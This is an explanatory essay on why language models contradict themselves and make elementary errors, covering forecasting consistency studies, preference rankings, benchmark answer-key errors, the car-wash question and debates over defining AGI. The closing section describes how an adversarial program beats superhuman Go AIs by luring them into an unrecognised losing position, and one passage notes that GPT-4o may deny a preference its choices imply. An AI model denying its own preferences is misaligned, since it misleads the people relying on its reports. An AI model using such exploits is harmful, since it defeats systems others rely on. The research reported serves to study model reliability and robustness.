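The profit is zero if p + q = 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers set as the limit for a pass, and forecasts of 0.70 and 0.45 give about 0.024. A contradiction of the same size counts as more serious when the forecasts are near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give the gambler more than five times as much profit as 0.5 and 0.6.

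OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets and 52% on questions drawn from news articles. The limit was stricter than the earlier one used for GPT-4, so these rates don't show that o1-mini was worse. Models with fewer contradictions also tended to forecast better, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85 across the two sets of questions and two ways of measuring contradictions. This may be partly because better models do better at both. The researchers also built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they targeted, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or forecast more accurately.

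Researchers have published few such measurements on current models. The most direct comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who gave seven models problems in which they had to infer a hidden fact. In one, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their past records how careful each source is. Potash asked for five probabilities in separate conversations:

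- that the plant will close
- that one of the sources, the Gazette, is careful
- that the Gazette is careless
- that the plant will close if the Gazette is careful
- that the plant will close if the Gazette is careless

The last four answers determine what the first should be. The Gazette has a 0.258 chance of being careful and a 0.742 chance of being careless. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if the Gazette is careless. The plant's overall chance of closing is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

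Potash used log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to measure the gap between the probability a model gave directly and the probability implied by its other answers. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that vary with the wording from gaps that persist.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
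|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average because it comes from a smaller set of questions and gives more weight to large gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but most of GLM's varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's mostly persisted, and asking again wouldn't remove it.

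All seven models did well on simple checks. Their probabilities for the possible states of the hidden fact typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, and they made almost no errors on straightforward calculations when given every number. The gaps were largest when a model had to combine several claims and turn phrases such as "almost always correct" into numbers. On those problems, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

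Occasional errors occurred even on simple problems. In one question, technicians charged batteries from two production lines and used slow charging more often on the line with the better batteries. DeepSeek gave the right success rate for each line and the right share of batteries from each, which together imply that 60.5% would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly. When asked for that figure directly, it answered 67.35%, which is the success rate among the batteries that the technicians had charged slowly.

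Longer reasoning didn't improve consistency. The two most consistent models used the fewest tokens, and a model was no more consistent when it happened to reason longer about one wording of a question than another. Within every model, answers with large gaps were about two to five times as far from the truth as answers with small ones, so users could treat a contradiction as a warning. But they couldn't tell from the contradiction alone which figure to trust. When the gap was large, the figure implied by Gemini's other answers was usually closer to the truth than its direct answer, while DeepSeek's and Haiku's direct answers were usually closer.

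Anthropic's Opus was much more consistent than its small, fast Haiku, as one would expect if scale helps. But the two may also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The evidence for the persistent gaps comes from only 83 cases per model, and some models ran with different reasoning settings.

### Preferences that form a ranking

A model can also contradict itself about what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot". They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose by coin flip.

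The researchers also tried to predict each model's choices from a single scale of value, or utility. They gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency, and estimated the chance that the model prefers x to y as

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. These predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent preferences emerge with scale. However, they measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of size or training computation.

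Critics have questioned how the method treats the order of the options. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A model that picks the first option both times has chosen the parrot over the alternative and then the alternative over the parrot. Averaging turns this contradiction into a 50–50 split, which counts as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging by arguing that a model forced to choose between equally good options has to pick something, and may do so by always taking the first. Averaging is reasonable if the aim is to find a model's underlying ranking. But the low rate of cycles describes the averaged preferences, and a user who asks once may still get an answer that depends on the order.

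Another objection is that answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does elsewhere, and some of the paper's own results support this. When models could answer freely, the largest ones named their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this preference if asked directly.

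*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the multiple-choice test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from fitting, so the original result wasn't limited to older models. The paper then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour, and reports a gap between what the models ranked highly and how they behaved. *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong post about experiments of this kind, explains the choice of tasks. Telling models to give their absolute best effort didn't raise scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests, but it did improve some writing, such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts, so the researchers used those writing tasks, where an effective incentive could have a visible effect. If a model doesn't work harder for an outcome it ranks highly, its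 stated preferences are a poor guide to its behaviour, even though its answers don't contradict each other.

Asking for amounts is a stricter test than asking for a ranking. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $900 for a laptop and $600 for a phone, the model should also judge that $300 would make up for swapping the laptop for the phone. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were judging somebody else's preferences and could always rank the laptop above the phone while contradicting themselves about how much more the person would pay for it.

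## Elementary errors in models that solve hard problems

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. If the question is elementary, the wrong answer is clear, because an ordinary person can answer the question and check it quickly. Questions count as elementary when people find them easy, but they may still be hard for a language model. For example, people can see the letters of a word and count them, but a model receives the word as tokens and must have learned how those tokens are spelt.

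An apparent elementary error can have several causes:

- The model lacks a fact. It can't say which country a village is in if it never learned that.
- The model misreads the question. When asked which of two historical events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out the right order and then gave the first event as its answer.
- The model slips while using a method it knows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how many six-seat buses a school needed for 4,422 pupils. It divided correctly and got exactly 737, then rounded up to 738.
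- The answer key is wrong. One question mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, and the key says 2.

The examples of misreading, slipping and a wrong answer key come from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025). A test score doesn't show why an answer was wrong, but follow-up tests can help identify the cause. Asking for the relevant fact on its own shows whether the model knows it, and asking the model to restate the question may expose a misreading. A random slip often disappears on another attempt, though some slips follow a pattern. Sonnet made its rounding error in 20% of similar problems when the right answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors. Somebody has to work through the question to find out that the answer key is wrong.

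### Larger models in 2023 and 2024

In September 2024 Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* in the journal Nature. They compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an international group of researchers had built. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and changes to the format of text, such as rewriting a date. The researchers looked at three things:

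- whether a model's errors fell on the questions that people find hard
- whether a model declined to answer when it couldn't solve a task
- whether it still got the answer right when the question came in different words, using 15 wordings for each kind of task

Models did better on questions that people find easy, but even the largest models made errors at every level of difficulty. Earlier models often avoided questions, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. Larger models and those with more training in following instructions were less affected by rewording, though the wording still affected their answers to some questions.

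The later models also gave more right answers, so the title's "less reliable" can mislead. Suppose an old model gets 40 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 50, while a new one gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The new model is more useful to someone who can check its answers, but someone who can't check them receives three times as many wrong answers, and the share of answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 30%.

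Several researchers commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Pablo Haya pointed out that Nature had received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later, so the models were out of date. When he tried some of the paper's examples on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it did much better than GPT-4 had. Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly difficult for language models and that few people use them for such tasks. Josep Curto noted that the participants were not experts in the subjects.

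Zhou and colleagues answered the complaint about old models by collecting failures from four newer ones, including o1-preview. That model unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has one m too many, instead of "yummy". It could also spend more than 100 seconds on a very hard task and then give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. These examples show that newer models still made such errors, but not whether the errors had become rarer, because the researchers chose which failures to include. Haya's informal test suggests that the errors had become rarer.

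Two other studies from 2024 changed the wording or details of simple problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. Models' scores fell when the researchers changed only the numbers, and fell much further when they added irrelevant details. In one problem, quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but a model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. Such details lowered accuracy by about 18 points for o1-preview and as much as 66 for a much smaller model.

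*Alice in Wonderland*, by Nezhurina and colleagues, used an even shorter puzzle: if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister, but many models said two. Vendrow and colleagues say the leading models of the time consistently failed such puzzles. The models in both studies are now old, and neither study shows how often such mistakes occur in ordinary, unaltered problems.

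### Simple tests with corrected answer keys

By the time models scored about 95% on GSM8K, developers had largely moved on to harder tests, and many assumed that the remaining errors came from the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues checked this assumption on 15 older tests, which covered mathematics, logic, reading texts and tables, common sense and, in one case, image understanding. They gave the questions to several models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They then corrected the key where it was wrong and removed questions that had no clear answer. They would have missed a faulty question if every model agreed with the key.

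As assumed, faulty questions and answer keys caused many of the models' apparent errors. They accounted for 77% on SVAMP, another set of word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. In one item from that test, somebody stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

After the corrections, larger models made fewer errors than smaller ones from the same developer. The table gives average error rates across five kinds of task, leaving out images.

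| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 6.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version): 1.1% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 7.0% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 4.2% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B: 4.0% | Llama 3.1 405B: 1.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small: 11.1% | Mistral Large: 3.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: 6.9% | GPT-4o (August version): 2.4% |

The models in each pair may also differ in training, so size may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, had the lowest error rate, 0.75%. It made no errors on the four easiest arithmetic tests and two errors in 274 questions on GSM8K. No model answered every question correctly across all the tests, and some performed much better on some tests than on others. OpenAI's o3-mini got only one GSM8K question wrong but missed 35 of 164 questions on a reading test.

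These scores, from January 2025, are better evidence about ordinary simple questions than the studies of altered puzzles, because nobody wrote the questions to make language models fail. They suggest that elementary errors become rarer as models improve, at least on familiar kinds of question.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question for chat assistants spread on social media. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but all four assistants in the original post recommended walking.

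Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 of them the car wash question. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 answered correctly on a single attempt. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Opper also had another company ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Some of the others may have answered carelessly, since they had only two buttons and no encouragement to think. The question is still elementary in the sense that people can answer it easily, even if some get it wrong.

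Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, was right every time, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the failing models are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. This may explain some of these results, because Opper used each provider's default settings, which can leave a model little or no time to reason. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, and the ordinary version was never right. But reasoning wasn't always enough, since Kimi K2 Thinking, also a reasoning model, was right only twice.

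Some models mentioned the right consideration and then ignored it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. Other models gave the right answer for bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving in the single test because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later attempts, it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

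Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied how distance affects the answer. They used seven models whose token probabilities they could read, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance they calculated

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A positive s means that the model favours walking. The researchers did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car must be at the car wash would favour driving at every distance. Instead, s fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. The need to bring the car therefore counted as one consideration among others, and at short distances the habit of recommending a walk usually outweighed it. Six of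 the seven models began to recommend driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance, mainly because it showed little preference for walking anywhere, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In Opper's test, which also required it to give its reasoning, it was right only once in ten attempts.

### Beyond the car wash

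Li and colleagues also wrote 142 everyday questions, each with an unstated condition, and tested 14 models on them. The models answered 84.2% correctly on average. They did worst on questions where something had to be physically present, as at the car wash, averaging 61.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on these. The car-wash error was therefore part of a wider class of errors, although the models handled most other unstated conditions well.

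In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 1,145 impossible requests full of distracting numbers. The types of request include carrying water in a slotted spoon and preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. To pass, a model has to point out the problem instead of producing a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%, while eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Models failed more often when requests contained more numbers, much as irrelevant details had hurt the older models' performance in *GSM-Symbolic*.

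These scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues kept only questions that a strong reasoning model had already failed, and they say they designed the test to expose weaknesses. The questions may also be especially hard for models similar to the one used to select them. Still, some newer models did improve on their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten points higher than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored four points higher than GPT-5.4. However, DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro scored 14.4%, compared with 23.8% for its older R1.

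Models often mentioned the problem and carried out the request anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44.0% of the questions and refused properly on only 27.1%. Wu and colleagues took cases where this happened from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the distracting story. The models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. Their evidence supports this for the cases they retested, but they didn't retest any in which the model never mentioned the problem, and in those the knowledge may have been missing.

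The newest models may be different. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), published on 9 November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, judges that the unevenness of Anthropic's latest model is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had it build a website about a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game in which the user had to ring bells, and the model's confident explanations of poems did not take account of what Auden had said about them. The model identified none of these problems until Mollick pointed them out.

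If Mollick is right, the remaining weaknesses are failures of taste and judgement, which are much harder to count than wrong answers. But this is one user's experience of one model, on large projects that he chose. He could easily miss an error that turns up once in several hundred simple questions. The tests by Li and Wu and their colleagues don't settle whether he is right either, because neither includes Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. In *I want to wash my car*, a later poll that Opper ran on its website, 36 of 49 models still recommended walking, but many of the models that Opper offers are old or small.

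### What a corrected example proves

Once a question becomes famous because models fail it, a model can get it right without improving on similar questions. Articles about the question enter the training data, developers may train on it deliberately, and a model with web search can look it up. In another poll by Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and gave the right reason, but it also cited accounts of the car-wash test and named models that pass it. We therefore can't tell from this answer how Sonar Pro would handle a similar question that nobody had written about.

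A prompt can also correct a model's answer to one question without removing the underlying weakness. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the bare question correctly in 20 attempts, but was right 85% of the time when instructions made it set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested such instructions on the newer Sonnet 4.6. On their own, they produced the right answer in all 100 attempts. When they were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in products, they produced it in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with the other. With the better of these two prompts, seven answers included the point that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

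Even a model that gets many such questions right may only have learned to prefer the cautious option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote each question in two versions. In one, the user wants to wash the car, and in the other to buy a gift card at the car wash, which needs no car. A model that takes account of the purpose will change its answer, while one that always recommends driving won't. The researchers wrote 100 pairs that differed by only a word or two in most cases, and had people confirm that the small change reversed the sensible answer. They scored each model by its selectivity:

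S = P(cautious option when needed) − P(cautious option when not needed)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always recommends the cautious option scores 0, even though it gets every question of the original kind right. The table shows five of the ten models tested.

| | Cautious option when needed | Cautious option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
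| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the original questions alone, but fourth of the ten on selectivity. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same people's answers to decide which questions to keep. Even so, the best models scored close to or slightly above it, so the results don't show a general inability to reason about unstated conditions.

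The pairs also cast doubt on improvements from prompts. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on the researchers' earlier questions, but its selectivity fell by 0.04. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model that they had planned in advance to test, only one helped. Automatic grading can also run into the same problem as the faulty answer key. When Li and colleagues told a grading model about the hidden condition, it marked nearly every correct answer as wrong in the versions where the condition no longer applied.

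To show that a class of errors has gone, a test needs new questions that weren't public when developers trained the model, and the model must be unable to look up the answers. The test should include versions in which the right answer changes, wordings that real users might choose, and the long prompts found in real products. It also needs many questions. A model that fails 20% of questions of a certain kind will still answer a single one correctly 80% of the time. A model that fails 1% has only about a 5% chance of answering 300 independent questions without an error (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A perfect score on 300 such questions is therefore good evidence that the model's failure rate is below 1%, but only on questions like those in the test.

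## The argument that general intelligence rules out elementary errors

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks a system that makes elementary errors can't yet be generally intelligent, however well it does on hard problems.

### The premises and a proposed test

Hassabis made his case at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Das, in *Modern systems good but inconsistent*, quotes the main steps. They amount to this argument:

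1. A general intelligence has the full range of human cognitive abilities and performs well across all of them.
2. Human experts don't fail trivial problems in their own field.
3. Current systems win gold medals at mathematics olympiads but still make mistakes in elementary mathematics.
4. Current systems are therefore not yet generally intelligent.

Hassabis's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that avoiding trivial errors is essential to general intelligence rather than a peculiarity of human minds.

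Hassabis uses "jagged" both for gaps between fields and for errors within a field. His example of a gap is chess, which he says general-purpose models play at almost amateur level. This is weak support for the argument, because most people play chess no better than that and are still generally intelligent. His example of errors within a field is mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he said that models can fail at elementary mathematics "if you pose the question in a certain way". This example is stronger, because a model that wins olympiad medals has shown expertise in mathematics.

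In 2025 Hassabis proposed a practical test of general intelligence, which was that a team of experts should need months to find an obvious flaw in the system. He said one person could find a flaw in the systems of the time within minutes. We can roughly translate this test into an error rate. Ten experts who each asked 100 easy questions a day would ask 60,000 in 60 working days. If they chose the questions at random, a system that failed one in 60,000 would make about one error in that time. Real testers would look for weak points, so for them to need months, the system would have to fail even less often on ordinary questions.

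People might not count as generally intelligent if general intelligence ruled out elementary errors. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, so a psychologist can find a repeatable error in most people within minutes.

### Whether human experts make trivial errors

People also fall for trick questions. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's poll chose to walk to the car wash.

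Hassabis's premise is about experts, and those people weren't answering as experts. But adults are experts in their native language, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that native English speakers occasionally say things like "I swimmed yesterday". So the premise is false if it means that experts never make trivial mistakes. It is more plausible if it means that they make them rarely and correct them when asked to check. A mathematician who blurts out "10 cents" will notice the mistake when adding up the two prices.

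Some of the models' errors don't look like slips of this kind. In Opper's test, most models gave the wrong answer about the car wash in all ten attempts. That supports Hassabis's claim about the systems of early 2026, but it is less clear how far the claim holds for the newest models, which the test didn't include.

### When an error shows missing ability

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what somebody does on a particular occasion. A speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the right form, while someone who can't follow Mandarin because they never learned it lacks the knowledge. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction. To apply it, psychologists find an obstacle that might hide an ability, remove the obstacle and test again.

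For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore measured how long babies looked at different objects. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

The same method can show that an ability really is missing. Chimpanzees may fail to learn English only because they can't pronounce it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since signing doesn't require pronunciation, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

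A language model may fail to show an ability because its tokens hide the letters of a word, because the setting leaves it no time to reason, or because of the format of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test of whether a model understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A model that has only been pretrained may be unable to answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to different continuations may still show that it has the ability.

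The errors that Wu and colleagues found are harder to classify, because the models they retested usually knew the relevant fact when asked about it without the distracting story. Whether an error shows a missing ability depends on which ability we mean. Here the story hid the models' knowledge of the fact, but they lacked the ability to notice which fact matters in a distracting story.

People may also apply the distinction unfairly by excusing human mistakes as slips while treating every machine mistake as proof of inability. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of bias "anthropofabulation", judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while ignoring people's errors on the same task. A fair comparison tests people and models under matching conditions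 and counts their errors the same way.

Reliability, however, depends on performance. A model that has learned that the car must be at the car wash but still recommends walking is no more useful to the car's owner than one that hasn't learned this.

### Whether human ideas of difficulty should count

Whether a task is easy depends on who or what is doing it. People's abilities are jagged compared with a calculator's, since most people can recognise a friend in a crowd but few can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the same New Delhi summit that people are extremely specialised. He thinks we consider ourselves general only because we can't imagine problems we don't understand. If he is right, a machine's failure at tasks people find easy shows only that it differs from us.

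Part of Hassabis's argument holds despite this objection, because some tasks are components of others for people and models alike. Olympiad proofs often include simple arithmetic and algebra, so a model that writes such proofs has shown that it can do both. If it then gets similar arithmetic wrong in a separate question, it is inconsistent. Misreading a clock is much weaker evidence against such a model's general intelligence, because proving a theorem doesn't involve reading clocks.

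People supervising a model tend to check its answers to questions they find hard and trust its answers to questions they find easy, so they are likely to miss its elementary errors.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Some researchers accept that models make mistakes but still consider them generally intelligent. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, defended this view in Nature in February 2026. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, says they look for evidence at three levels:

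- basic literacy and adequate conversation
- expert performance, such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries

Chen and colleagues judge that the best models have reached the first two levels, and point out that few people reach the third. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, since no individual knows everything or solves every problem. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they answer the objection that models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, by noting that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert those confidently.

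In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A large enough table of prepared answers could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answers, which Maudlin considers relevant evidence.

Fourati (2025) points out in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that people who do well in one broad kind of mental ability tend to do well in others. An olympiad medal is therefore good evidence that a person can also do everyday arithmetic and read a clock. It is weaker evidence that a machine can, because a machine's abilities may not go together in the same way. Chen and colleagues want to judge people and machines by the same evidence, but the same test result can justify different conclusions about the two.

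Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to the essay in Nature. In the longer version that Marcus published, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that AGI originally meant flexible and robust competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that claims of its arrival depend on a weaker definition. They argue that good answers can come from poor methods. In one study, models and people often agreed on how reliable various news sources were. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people frequently held back from a firm judgement, while the models tended to remain confident.

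The reply's claim that AI's mathematical results are only proofs of isolated problems, found by recombining existing techniques, may be out of date. It would be harder to defend if the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI claimed in September 2026 is correct. But that result doesn't resolve the complaint about reliability, because the code meant to verify the solution doesn't match the paper published with it.

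Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also list "resistance to systematic failure" among the criteria for AGI. People fail systematically too, for example on the bat-and-ball question, so this criterion needs a threshold. If the threshold is human performance, researchers have to give people and models the same questions. Li and colleagues did this with their paired everyday questions, and the best models scored about as well as people.

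### How definitions of AGI treat weak spots

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and scores each out of 10, for a total of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories.

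Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so on this definition any serious weakness rules it out. Below 100, strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system could score 90 while remembering nothing new, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

Fourati turns this idea into a formula. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the overall score is

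((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. A system that scores 90 in one ability and 10 in another gets 50 with p = 1, 30 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 with p = −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati's combined measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
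|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% |

The average for GPT-5 is one point higher here than in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because any zero score makes the product of the scores zero. Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and a different number would have changed the 16% and, to some extent, the 24%. The formula is more informative when no score is zero. If GPT-5's memory score rose to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would be about 55%.

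Neither scoring method captures the errors Hassabis describes, which occur within a single field. A system that scored 99% in every ability would get 99% overall for any value of p, even if all its mistakes were absurd. Hendrycks and colleagues do test for hallucinations, and both models scored zero, but that test is worth only four points. The ten abilities they measure don't include dependability over repeated attempts. Marcus, one of their co-authors, cites their definition to support making resistance to failure a criterion of AGI, but their scores mainly measure gaps between abilities.

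Hassabis's standard for AGI exceeds the abilities of one well-educated adult. In an October 2026 interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine, also published by Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he described AGI as having the full cognitive range of the human brain. At the New Delhi summit, he had suggested testing whether a model trained only on knowledge from before 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no one could pass that test, so his standard combines the highest achievements of human brains with an expert's dependability in every field.

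The choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, or under one by François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, who equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions left the question open because there wasn't enough evidence that AI could replace workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so others might rate some definitions differently.

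### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers a direct test of whether great skill in a field rules out elementary errors in it. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat KataGo through repeated games against a fixed copy of it. The training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

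The attacking program plays so poorly that it loses even to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones is in danger, which KataGo fails to recognise in time. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human experts can also use the attack without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that even novices can easily learn to defend against it.

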